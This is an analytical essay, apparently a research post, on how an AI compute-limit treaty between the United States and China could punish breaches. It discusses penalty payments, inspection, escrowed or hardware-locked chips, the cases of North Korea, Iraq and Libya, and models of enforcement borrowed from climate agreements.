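Even with such a rule, no punishment can push a player's payoff below a certain floor. In Safronov and Strulovici's theorem, that floor is the larger of what the player can secure alone and what it gets when its rival does best. With Gan's payoffs, these are 1.0 and 0.6, so the floor is 1.0, which is low enough to allow any punishment a treaty would need.

The floor is much higher if the victim is afraid to advance alone. For the government that puts the danger of a lone advance at 40%, the best outcome is mutual restraint. That outcome is worth 2.5 to each state, so the other state's floor rises to 2.5. If the other state breaches the agreement, it only has to propose a return to the limit. The victim accepts because it can't do better by refusing, and the breach goes unpunished. Explicit bargaining therefore leaves the more worried government as exposed as it was under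 one-sided advance.

Payments remove this weakness. If money can change hands, the victim's best outcome becomes restraint plus a payment, and a demand for money can reward the victim for rejecting the violator's offer. This is an advantage for a treaty that needs its punishments to survive, although Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, regard it as a drawback of money because it lets players fine anyone who suggests abandoning a bad arrangement.

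The right to make proposals also matters. In Safronov and Strulovici's model, a player that never gets to propose anything can end up with only the payoff it can secure alone. A treaty could try to use this by suspending a defaulting state's right to propose amendments until it pays, but the state's president could still make proposals by telephone. Their theorem also concerns players who value the next round almost as much as the present one, and it does not establish that a discount factor of 0.9 is high enough.

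Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, build a different model in which the players can make payments and negotiate at the start of each period. If they fail to agree, they may play in a way that is bad for both. If they agree, they play as well as they can and split the gain. In this model a race would rarely happen, but the prospect of one would affect the settlement. Suppose the two states bargain as equals. If disagreement leads to a round of racing and nothing afterwards, it hurts both equally and gives the victim no claim to a payment. If it leads to a round in which the victim advances alone, splitting the gain from avoiding that round evenly gives the victim a payment of 1.3. Three such rounds would raise the payment to 3.5, enough to deter a breach. The treaty should therefore make disagreement worse for the suspect than for the victim.

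### Obstacles the payoffs leave out

So far we have assumed that the suspect loses only the payment. A real government would also consider what happens after it pays. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. He thinks explanations based on threats being weak or not credible miss half of the problem. A target gives in only if it believes that doing so will spare it the punishment, but whatever a government does to make its threats more convincing tends to weaken the target's belief that it will be spared. Pauly calls this the *assurance dilemma*.

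If the suspect doubts the promise and expects a new demand every round whether or not it has paid, it will pay at most 1.5 each time, well below the 2.9 needed for deterrence. It has reason to expect more demands, because a payment looks like a confession. Pauly finds that targets fear that their concessions will reveal new information and invite further threats. They also face several demands at once, sometimes from several governments. A Chinese government that paid for a breach might see the United States tighten its chip export controls the next week for unrelated reasons, and conclude that paying had achieved nothing.

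Pauly suggests three ways for the accuser to make its promise more believable. It can attach each demand to its own punishment, so that the target avoids some punishment by meeting some of the demands. It can show that it controls any ally or agency that might punish the target anyway. And it can tell the target what the accuser already knows, so that a concession reveals nothing new. The third is awkward when the knowledge comes from spies.

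Opposition at home may stop a government that wants to pay. A suspect that expects three rounds of racing is only about 1.2 better off if it pays at once, so it would refuse if paying did more political damage than that. The damage could be large in the United States. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules. Anyone who believes this would see an American payment to China as surrender. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending and courts decide property claims. A president might promise chips or money he has no power to deliver, and his rival could mistake his failure for defiance.

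Friedman's main objection is that two governments may both fear uncontrolled AI and still reject any bargain that leaves the other ahead. The payoffs used here already include the value of strategic control, but they give a state no reason to mind its rival's gains as such. If each government subtracts from its own payoff a fraction w of its rival's, a payment hurts the suspect twice, and returning to the agreement is worth less to it because the rival also benefits. The most the suspect would pay falls to 15(1 − w)/(1 + w), which is 5 when w is one half. At the same w, the minimum payment needed for deterrence rises from 2.9 to 4.5, because the violator now also values the harm it does to the victim. If w exceeds about 0.53, the minimum is larger than the maximum, and no payment can work. I would not be surprised if some officials in both capitals already thought that way.

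A suspect can also leave the treaty, as Canada did when it withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. This changes nothing in the model, because withdrawal leads at worst to a permanent race, which the ceiling of 15 already allows for. In practice, withdrawal may damage the state's reputation less than a default would, because withdrawal is lawful and default is not. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods, which would give the victim time to respond, and the treaty could keep existing debts payable during them.

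The largest penance a suspect would accept is smaller if the agreement looks likely to fail anyway. According to Friedman, the designers of Plan A estimate a roughly 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If a round lasts a year and every such failure means a return to racing, that risk lowers the largest acceptable penance from 15 to about 9.6. This is still well above 2.9, but a suspect that expected the agreement to end within two years would accept only a penance below 2.9 to save it.

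### Why an innocent state might refuse inspection

A suspected state that is unwilling to compensate the victim could instead let inspectors clear its name. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it might refuse this too. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unprofitable, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep to the deal. If making cheating unprofitable requires enough openness to invite such exploitation, the two states cannot make a deal, however much both would gain from one.

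Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, a deal would always be possible. Even a state with an enormous temptation to cheat could make itself transparent enough that cheating was no longer worthwhile, and it would lose nothing by doing so. They conclude that states are secretive about weapons because they fear how a rival would use whatever else it saw.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to agree on limits for air and land forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want other countries to find out. Inspectors would have exposed the shortage even if everything Britain declared had been true.

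The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the 1980s when they banned intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually realised that it could not accept its own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The 1987 treaty instead allowed intrusive inspections at a limited set of places. At one production plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected and judged that risk acceptable.

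Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be mild where civilian companies run the sites and much about them is already public, and severe where the activity the treaty limits shares a building with military or security secrets. By that standard, a state could fairly safely open a large commercial data centre to inspectors, but not a cluster that serves its intelligence agencies. Routine monitoring under an AI treaty would mostly involve commercial data centres. An inspection after an alarm is more likely to involve the sensitive clusters, since an accuser will ask to see the places its rival has kept closed. A state would therefore find inspection as penance harder to accept than the routine monitoring that both states agreed to when they signed.

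### Paying without confessing

The treaty could make payment easier to accept by not assigning blame. It could call the payment an adjustment that follows any alarm the suspect doesn't explain within a fixed time, and state that paying is not an admission of guilt. This wording would be accurate, since most alarms are likely to be false, and it would not weaken deterrence, which depends on the size of the payment. It would also preserve the shared verdict that prevents a feud.

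No-fault payments would not persuade everyone. The suspect's domestic opponents will call the payment a tribute whatever the treaty says, and the victim's public may complain that the rival has paid to escape punishment. A payment also doesn't shut down a hidden program. A large enough payment cancels the violator's gain from any single round of cheating, but a program that runs for years may produce a lead that no series of payments would offset. No-fault payments therefore suit minor anomalies better than signs of a large secret program.

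Under mutual inspection, each side would open a comparable number of sites after an alarm, so neither would appear to be the accused. The accuser would also have to expose some of its own secrets, which gives it a reason not to raise alarms lightly. However, the same number of visits can harm one side much more than the other. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States, as the more open society, favoured inspections during the Cold War while the Soviet Union resisted them. China would probably resist for similar reasons, whereas American laboratories, if they were ahead, would have more technical secrets to lose.

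A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state had complied would in principle avoid the conflict. But both governments would have to trust it to report compliance honestly and to pass nothing else to the rival. Iraq's experience with inspectors in the 1990s gives any suspected cheater reason to doubt that inspectors would keep its secrets.

### North Korea, Iraq and Libya

No state has yet faced a demand for penance over AI, but three governments have faced suspicion over nuclear or other banned weapons and had to decide whether to open up, pay or refuse. The pressure on them and what they expected to gain by complying differed greatly.

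In early 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, saying they were military. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, had asked for the inspection because its samples did not match what North Korea had declared about its plutonium. American satellite photographs suggested that the sites held nuclear waste that could resolve the discrepancy. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

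North Korea was under considerable pressure. It had lost its Soviet patron, the United States sought United Nations sanctions, and in 1994 the Pentagon prepared options for striking Yongbyon. But a war would have devastated South Korea and killed many Americans, so the punishment threatened the accusers too. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and it could put off the disputed inspections until much of the construction was complete. The freeze held for about eight years, so Washington gained something from the bargain. But the accusers compensated the suspect for returning to the limit, which is the reverse of penance.

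Iraq is the more troubling case because it had little left to hide. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programs as a condition of the ceasefire and the lifting of sanctions. *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar notice, dates the secret destruction of Iraq's banned weapons to the summer of 1991. It adds that Iraqi officials still acted as though they were hiding something after Saddam Hussein ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995.

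Few suspected cheaters have faced more pressure than Iraq. It had imported 70% of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals before the war, and comprehensive sanctions cut it off from world trade while American air strikes remained a constant possibility. Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraq chapter of Pauly's book, he did not think defiance was worth enduring them, but he could not work out how to end them.

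At first, Iraq tried to admit only what the inspectors already knew and secretly destroy the rest. Its leaders feared that any new admission would anger Washington and embarrass the governments that spoke up for Iraq at the United Nations. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had surrendered all his weapons and received not even a piece of bread in return. In 1995 the defection of his son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, forced new admissions, which mainly proved that the earlier ones had been false. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how both further revelations and continued denial made relief from sanctions unlikely. She adds that the leadership struggled to control its subordinates.

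Coe and Vaynman put more weight on Saddam's fear for his life. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at his palaces and at the offices of the Special Security Organization, which guarded him as well as concealing the weapons programs. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Pauly thinks that doubt about sanctions relief was the main obstacle until 1998, and that Saddam's fear explains more of Iraq's behaviour after that, when Washington had made plain that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power.

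Both explanations apply to penance, because a suspect has no reason to comply if it expects to be punished anyway, and a strong reason not to if it expects inspectors to help overthrow it. Iraq also lacked the choice described earlier, because no payment would have excused it from inspection. Refusing harmed Iraq far more than any payment could have. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States invaded in 2003 mainly to prevent Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, though it only suspected that Iraq was pursuing them.

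Libya both paid compensation and disarmed. The United Nations had imposed sanctions on it in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, which killed 270 people, and American sanctions were older. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the victims' families and accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials, but did not admit that the government had ordered the attack. The following year its prime minister said that Libya had paid to buy peace and had not accepted guilt, although his government soon retracted the remark. The agreed wording was close to the least admission of fault that the other side would tolerate.

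Libya was to pay each family in instalments: $4 million when the United Nations lifted its sanctions, another $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when it removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Libya could therefore see what it would get for each payment, which is roughly what Pauly recommends when he advises coercers to separate their demands.

Libya disarmed in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. By then American forces had overthrown Saddam, and in October Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Historians still disagree about whether the invasion of Iraq or Libya's long effort to get sanctions lifted mattered more. The seizure probably helped in either case, because Libya revealed little by admitting to a program that the other side had just found evidence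 of.

Libya's reward lasted only until 2011, when a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea declared that the disarmament deal had been a trick to make Libya defenceless. Even if that was wrong, any government deciding whether to open its secret sites can now cite Libya as a reason not to.

The accusers in these cases also differed in how much waiting hurt them. Sanctions on Iraq damaged American diplomacy, and *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) describes how the resulting humanitarian crisis lowered America's international standing. Yet the United States kept the sanctions in place for more than a decade, because they hurt it far less than they hurt Iraq. It could be similarly patient with Libya. A race in AI would hurt the United States and China about equally, so neither could expect to outlast the other. The nearest parallel is North Korea in 1994, where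 the accusers gave in.

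## Chips and other assets pledged in advance

A suspected cheater can refuse to compensate the victim because it still holds the assets it is supposed to hand over. In an escrow, each state gives an asset to an independent holder when the agreement begins. The state gets the asset back if it complies and forfeits it if it breaches the agreement. The victim then doesn't have to race to make the violator give in, which helps when a race would hurt both sides equally.

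### Why a pledge is harder to escape than a fine

With Gan's payoffs, a violator has to lose as much from forfeiting a pledge as it would from a fine, which is 0.78 if monitors discover every breach and 2.9 at the alarm rates assumed earlier. But a violator pays a fine only if the agreement is worth more to it than the fine, so no fine can exceed 15, and a violator that has gained a permanent lead pays nothing. The holder of a deposit could take it even if it were worth more than 15 or the violator had gained a permanent lead.

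Suppose a breach is certain to produce a lead worth 32, the value used earlier. No fine would deter it, but a deposit of 7.8 would, because the violator would end up with 3.2 + 0.9 × (32 − 7.8), which is just under the 25 it would get by complying. This depends on two doubtful assumptions, that the holder can still act against a violator with such a lead and that the violator still cares about the deposit.

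The economist Oliver Williamson analysed pledges of this kind in 1983 as an exchange of hostages. In his main example, a supplier has to buy specialised equipment for a customer who may later cancel the order. The supplier can afford to invest if the customer hands over something valuable that the supplier keeps after a cancellation. But the supplier may then try to provoke a cancellation to keep the hostage. The best hostage is therefore one that the owner values highly and the holder does not. Williamson illustrates this with a king who loves his two daughters equally and should send the less beautiful one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

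Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, apply deposits to a group in which everyone gains if all contribute, but each member would rather leave contributing to the others. Every player is first asked to pay a deposit. If all of them pay, each gets its deposit back if it contributes its share. If anyone doesn't pay, all deposits are refunded and the group plays the ordinary game without them. They prove that with suitable deposits, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pay and then contribute in full.

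For example, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed gives each of the four 0.4 tokens. The group receives 1.6 for each token, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player gains 12 by keeping all 20. A deposit of more than 12 removes that gain. Refusing to make the deposit doesn't help either, because the others then contribute nothing, and the player ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 it would have had if everyone had contributed fully.

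An AI treaty could copy the second rule, so that neither state's limit applies until both deposits are in place. The refund is harder to copy because a player in Gerber and Wichardt's game contributes only once, while a state has to keep complying with a compute limit.

### Chips abroad that the owner can still use

If an asset sits idle in escrow and will never be returned, it gives its owner no reason to comply, because the owner has already lost it. A refundable asset deters a breach only until it is returned. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, an idle deposit of 10 due back in ten rounds is worth only 3.5 to its owner today, though that value rises as the refund approaches.

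In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest AI chips as an asset that a state could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. The United States would house a large number of them in a jurisdiction where it has little control, and train and run its models on them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Until then, pledging them would cost the United States much less than pledging an asset that sat idle.

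Patell and Guest imagine that the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. They ask how it could reassure those countries beforehand that it would not use the AI that way, since a rival might otherwise attack first. The promise would bind only the United States and would not limit its compute, and a breach would be easy to notice.

States could use the same arrangement to enforce a compute limit, but the difficulties would be different. A secret training run is much harder to detect than an attack on another country, so the holder of the chips would more often have to act on doubtful evidence. The deposit could be smaller, though, because a compute limit aims to catch a violator before it becomes dominant. Both states could also pledge assets, which might be easier to defend at home than a one-sided concession. Still, Patell and Guest consider it very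 unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and they do not claim that it should.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a similar idea for inspection in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A third country or an international institution would run a neutral data centre whose hardware both sides have checked, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The centre would mainly test whether a state's AI work complies with the rules, without showing that work to the other side.

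Harack and colleagues add that states could do some of their ordinary AI development on neutral territory. A state that left the agreement could then not take all its computing power with it. They suggest that the participants move more of their compute there step by step, each matching the other. In their proposal, a state loses the chips by leaving the agreement, so using the same chips for penance would require an added rule for partial forfeiture after a breach.

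They see security as the main technical obstacle, because nobody has publicly shown how to protect an AI data centre against the most capable attackers. A state that trains its best models at a foreign site risks losing the models as well as the chips. It might therefore use the pledged chips only for less sensitive work, such as serving customers.

### From deposit to top-up

Suppose the United States and China each place a tenth of their AI chips in third countries before the limit takes effect. The hosts check the serial numbers and test a sample of the chips, since a state could otherwise pledge broken ones. Both countries then connect remotely and use the chips within their quotas.

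Monitoring continues at home as it would without a pledge, and the hosts also have to account for the deposit. Two rules in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would help. States avoid putting AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computer hardware, so that a host could switch off the chips without disrupting, say, a bank's records. Broken or surplus chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner could not remove part of its deposit by calling it scrap.

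Someone also has to decide whether a breach has occurred. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, distinguishes the technical means of enforcing an AI agreement from the institution that penalises violations. An escrow needs both, because a host that can switch off the chips still needs an instruction to do so. If both states must consent to that instruction, as they must to decisions of the two-member council in the MIRI draft, the violator will refuse.

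The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this deadlock by reversing the default. As Patell and Guest describe it, any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious violation, and United Nations sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within a set time to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could likewise let a finding take effect unless a neutral body stopped it within a fixed time. This would also give accusers more power, so the treaty would still need the safeguards against false accusations.

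The host could suspend the owner's remote access while the neutral body deliberated. An innocent state would lose the use of its chips for a few weeks, which is a much smaller injustice than losing the chips. If the body confirmed the breach, the violator would forfeit an amount set in the treaty. Otherwise, access would resume.

After a forfeiture, the violator has to refill the deposit, or it will have less to lose from its next breach. It could refuse, just as it could refuse to pay a fine. The treaty can penalize refusal if the initial deposit covers several breaches. With 8.7 in escrow, a forfeiture of 2.9 leaves 5.8, and the violator could lose another 2.9 for each round in which it failed to top up. A state that means to comply gives up little by adding chips it can go on using, so a refusal would also give the victim reason to expect another breach.

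### How large the deposit must be, and when it goes back

Patell and Guest compare several ways for a state to back up a promise. Money that the state spends regardless of what it does later is weak evidence that it will keep its word, because a government planning to break the promise would spend the money too. In their basic model of a deposit, both a restrained and an aggressive government hand it over, and neither breaks the promise if the deposit is at least as large as the gain from a breach. So the deposit can deter both kinds of government without showing the rival which kind it faces.

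Pledging assets in advance is useful if governments change. Patell and Guest worry that an aggressive government may succeed a restrained one, or that a restrained government may become aggressive as dominance comes within reach. The deposit would have to be large enough to deter the most aggressive government that might come to power, so setting its size would involve guesswork.

They also worry that advanced AI could make a country so rich that a deposit which looks enormous today would seem trivial. Even without that, a fixed number of chips, like a debt set in chips, loses value as computing power grows. The deposit should therefore be a share of the current stock, with each state sending a tenth of its new chips abroad.

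A deposit that grows with the amount of computing power may still not keep up with the temptation to cheat. If a decisive lead is worth 100 rather than 32, the deposit needed to deter a breach certain to produce that lead rises from 7.8 to about 76, three times what the whole agreement is worth to either state. No realistic number of chips would be enough. Patell and Guest mention assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but I doubt that the threat of losing them would deter a government on the verge of world dominance.

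So a deposit, like any other penance, mainly deters breaches that monitors are likely to discover early. The 2.9 calculated earlier is enough to deter those breaches if the alarm rates are right.

If a treaty has no planned end, the chips can stay abroad indefinitely, and the owner can exchange old ones for new. Replacements should arrive before the old chips leave, because an owner could otherwise empty the deposit while claiming to replace old chips. If the limit has an end date, the holder should keep the full deposit until then and for as long afterwards as monitors might need to discover a late breach. Returning it in yearly instalments would be fairer to the owners, but protection would then be weakest in the final years, when a head start into the period without limits might be most valuable.

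Patell and Guest consider returning the deposit long after the United States reaches some threshold in AI development. Its rivals could use that time to catch up or to negotiate a new international order. This timing suits their case better than it would suit a mutual limit, where both states need protection for as long as the limit lasts.

### Whom to trust with the chips

Having the two states hold each other's deposits would achieve very little. If China broke the limit and the United States kept the Chinese chips, China could keep the American ones. With equal deposits, each would lose one set of chips and gain another, so the violator would escape punishment. For the same reason, a false accusation would gain the accuser nothing, but that isn't enough to justify the deposits if they don't deter cheating.

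A third country can avoid this exchange if it acts independently. Harack and colleagues recommend a host that is not strongly aligned with either side. Such a country may still depend on one of them for trade or military protection, and the violator would presumably exploit that dependence. Splitting the deposit among several hosts makes this harder. Suppose five countries hold equal shares and a violator could intimidate any two of them. The violator then risks losing only three fifths of the deposit, so the total has to rise from 2.9 to 4.8.

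Using several hosts would also give each one less power over the owners. Harack and colleagues think that a small data centre used only for verification would give its host little diplomatic leverage, and that having several in different countries would prevent any one host from extracting concessions by threatening to shut its site down. Hosts holding a tenth of both superpowers' computing power would have more leverage, and would probably ask for something in return.

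A host that could keep forfeited chips would have an interest in declaring a breach, so it should not receive any of them or judge the case. A host may also be reluctant to switch chips off, because large data centres bring in fees and switching off a superpower's chips might lose it a customer permanently. Paying hosts for a fixed term, whether or not the chips are running, would reduce this reluctance.

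The owner might also take the chips back by force. Harack and colleagues assume that any host can seize a site on its own territory, even one that foreign guards protect like an embassy. But a host that can overpower the owner's guards may be unable to stop the owner's army. Patell and Guest note that a country able to threaten its rivals' survival could probably also recover its deposit. Their partial remedy is for the holder to destroy the assets as soon as it notices the breach, so the owner would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time.

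Under a compute limit, the early stage of a breach would rarely justify an invasion. The owner is more likely to attack the host's computer systems or bribe its staff. Destroying the chips immediately would be reckless when the alarm may be false. The host could suspend access first, and destroy the chips only if the owner actually tries to seize the site.

Harack and colleagues also write that each side might insist on the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory in a neutral data centre, so that an attacker could not steal its secrets. A violator could use that right to destroy its chips before the victim received them. The deterrent would remain because the violator would still lose its deposit, but the victim would get nothing.

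### Handing the deposit over or destroying it

Forfeiture to the victim is penance in the full sense. The violator loses 2.9, the victim gains 2.9, and both stay within the limit. Destroying the assets barely qualifies as penance because, like idling, it leaves the victim no better off than under the agreement.

The two states can also easily negotiate to avoid destruction if they can jointly instruct the holder to cancel it. If they split the 2.9 they save equally, the violator loses only 1.45, half of what it must lose for the pledge to deter it. A pledge that ends in destruction therefore needs a holder that refuses to cancel the destruction even when both states ask. Handing the chips to the victim needs no such rule, because any chips the violator keeps are a loss to the victim.

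Destroying the chips is quick, and it still suits a government that fears AI itself or false accusations. But the choice raises the problem Williamson described. If the victim can use the chips, they provide compensation but also a motive for false charges. Chips that only the owner can use remove that motive and give the holder no reason to keep them, but they can't compensate anyone. An escrow at least separates the holder from the victim, so the chips can be valuable to the state that receives them without enriching the country that guards them.

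Handing over pledged chips would be simpler than shipping chips from the violator's own data centres. The pledged chips could stay in place while the host erased the violator's data and gave the victim remote access for a set time, along with enough extra quota to use them. Access would then revert to the owner and cooperation would resume. If the United States were the violator, its government would have to exempt this arrangement from its recent restrictions on Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

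### Locks inside the chips

A state could also pledge chips without sending them abroad, if it no longer had sole control over whether they worked. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a way to do this in *Part III* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a small security processor, which could block computations that break the agreed rules. The processor would accept new rules only with cryptographic signatures from a set of approvers, probably major states. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock unless it received a new version.

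They also describe a simpler mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing power by withholding operating licences. In effect, each state would pledge most of its chips. No host would have to guard them, and the size and length of a forfeiture could be matched to the breach. For example, a violator might lose the licences for a tenth of its chips for three months. Disabling the chips would not compensate the victim, but the treaty could add the same amount to the victim's quota.

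Under the mutual veto, a violator that lost its licences could withhold the victim's too. Both would then have idle chips, which would again tempt the victim to forgive the breach. The treaty could avoid this by adding a neutral third signatory and requiring any two of the three signatures for a licence. After a Chinese breach, the United States and the neutral party could refuse to license some of China's chips while continuing to license America's. China and the neutral party could do the same after an American breach.

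The neutral signatory would be as open to bribes and threats as the host of a data centre. Aarne and Petrie warn that with three approvers, any two might collude to make demands on the third. Requiring unanimity would be worse in other ways because, as Harack and colleagues point out, every keyholder would have a veto and every place that stored a key would become a target. If licences needed five keys, destroying any one of them would block every licence.

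The owner also keeps physical possession of the chips, so it would try to break the lock, where it might otherwise try to raid a foreign data centre. Harack and colleagues think that an owner could easily get around simple locks on the racks that hold the chips, while locks built into the chips might be extremely difficult to defeat. But manufacturers would need at least a few years to design and mass-produce new chips with built-in locks. Chips already in use would remain outside the pledge or have to go into a conventional escrow.

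In the worst case, a state could use the pledge against its rival. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that has secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips. If it refused to sign the next update, its rival's chips would be disabled while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree. That would prevent a single state from blocking the extension, unless there are only two approvers, since a majority would then require both.

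Locks could also slow the victim's response. Aarne and Petrie expect that agreements that rely on inspection alone would often be more stable than ones that build binding rules into the chips, because the victim of a breach could drop its own restrictions at once. A state whose chips still enforced the old rules would need time to unlock them, and the violator would use that time to extend its lead. The two-of-three rule could also help with this if the treaty let the victim and the neutral signatory lift the limit on the victim's chips after a confirmed breach.

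Their model shows roughly how much a longer head start matters. In it, continued cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth at most 1.5, and a race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. At those limits, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if moving first gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If the locks delayed the victim enough to raise that chance to 90%, a breach would be worth about 1.22. The violator would then have to lose a deposit worth at least 22% of the value of continued cooperation just to offset the advantage the locks had given it.

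## Penance among many countries: climate theory and the Kyoto penalty

An AI limit might begin with the United States and China, but a lasting agreement would also have to cover those of their allies that have chips, laboratories and data centres. With more than two parties, every country except the violator is a victim. If the victims all punish a breach by abandoning their own restraint, they harm one another as well as the violator, so they are again tempted to forgive the breach. Economists have studied this problem mostly for climate agreements, in which every country benefits from the others' emission cuts and would rather not pay for its own.

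### When everyone else punishes

Suppose five countries promise to cut their emissions. Each cut costs the country that makes it 4 and is worth 3 to each of the five, including that country. If all five make their cuts, each receives 15 in benefits, pays 4 and is left with 11. If one country stops cutting while the others continue, it loses 3 in benefits but saves 4, so it gains 1 by breaching and ends up with 12.

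Under the two-party form of penance, the violator would cut alone for a round while the other four do nothing. Each of the four would then get 3, instead of the 11 it could get by forgiving. The table shows how the result changes if fewer countries suspend their cuts.

| Countries that suspend their cuts | Each of them gets | The violator gets | Each innocent country that keeps cutting gets |
|---|---|---|---|
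| None (forgiveness) | – | 11 | 11 |
| One | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Two | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Three | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Four | 3 | −1 | – |

A punisher does better than under the agreement only if it punishes alone. Suspending its cut lowers the violator's payoff by 3, which is enough to deter a breach if the discount factor is at least one third. But the three innocent countries that keep cutting also lose 3 each, because a suspended cut harms everyone equally. With only two countries, there would be no bystanders, and the punisher would get 3 instead of the 2 it gets when both cut.

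### Barrett's limit

The economist Scott Barrett turned this into a general limit on cooperation in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), which he published the next year as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*. In his model, a country's payoff is dz − c if it cuts its emissions and bz if it does not, where z is the number of countries that cut. The example above uses b = d = 3 and c = 4. Barrett assumes that all countries are identical, that each makes its full cut or none, that each sees what the others did, and that each cares about the next round almost as much as the present one.

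His rule, called Getting Even, tells a country to cut unless it has defaulted less often than any of the others. After a single breach, the violator therefore cuts alone for a round while all the others suspend their cuts. Each punisher gets b, and would get dN − c by forgiving, where N is the number of countries. The punishment survives renegotiation only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

In the example the right-hand side is 7/3, so even three countries are too many. With b = 2, d = 3 and c = 10, the limit is four countries. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, the limit is 150, but each of those 150 countries then has a cost of 149 for benefits worth 150. A higher cost makes suspending one's own cut more attractive, so the threat to do so is more credible, but it also makes the agreement less valuable. Barrett concludes that nearly all the world's countries can cooperate fully only when they gain little from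 doing so.

He also finds that it would not help much if governments always honoured the treaties they signed, because they could still stay out. With five countries and the payoffs in the example, only two would sign, and they would get 2 each while the three outsiders got 6 each. When b equals d, the largest group that can cooperate fully is the same size as before. On this view, the hard part of enforcement is keeping countries in, because a treaty that deters its members from leaving also deters them from cheating. The worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left.

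Barrett's formula predicts, oddly, that raising the cost of an emissions cut will lead more countries to make it, and that adding countries to the group will not change how many cooperate. *The Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Helland and Hovi, 2004) tested both predictions in a laboratory experiment that closely followed the model's assumptions, and found very little support for either. The formula therefore seems to predict poorly how many countries will cooperate, and is more useful as a warning that a punishment that works between two parties can fail among three.

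### Letting only some members punish

Barrett claims that no other strategy can support a larger group. Under his test, a punishment fails if the countries other than the violator would collectively gain by forgiving. Later models use Farrell and Maskin's weak test, which a punishment fails only if forgiving would make every country better off. A punishment can therefore pass the weak test even if it benefits a few members and harms the rest.

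*Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) divides the world into two regions, each with its own agreement. After a breach, only the other members in the violator's region suspend their cuts. This can double the number of countries that take part. With the example's payoffs, a global treaty can hold two members, but two regional treaties can hold two each. When all four countries cut, each gets 8. If one stops, its regional partner suspends its own cut for a round and gets 9, so the partner has no reason to forgive the breach.

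Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, return to a single treaty and limit how many members may punish. Their strategy, Penance-m, has m countries suspend their cuts while the violator and everyone else keep cutting. Applied to Barrett's payoffs with b = d, it has to satisfy two conditions:

δdm ≥ c − d and dm ≤ c.

The left-hand condition makes it unprofitable to breach the agreement or to refuse the penance. The right-hand condition ensures that the punishers do at least as well by punishing as by forgiving. With d = 3 and c = 4, one punisher satisfies both conditions. With c = 10, three do, provided that δ is at least 0.78. Neither condition depends on the size of the group, so in principle the rule works as well for 200 countries as for five. If the countries are patient enough, some whole number m nearly always satisfies both conditions.

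The treaty has to name the punishers in advance or choose them by a fixed rule, because a punisher gets more than a bystander. In the five-country example, the punisher gets 12 and each bystander gets 8. *International environmental agreements between asymmetric countries* (Takashima, 2018) extends this kind of model to two types of country and finds that stability depends on how their benefit-cost ratios compare, not on how many countries of each type take part.

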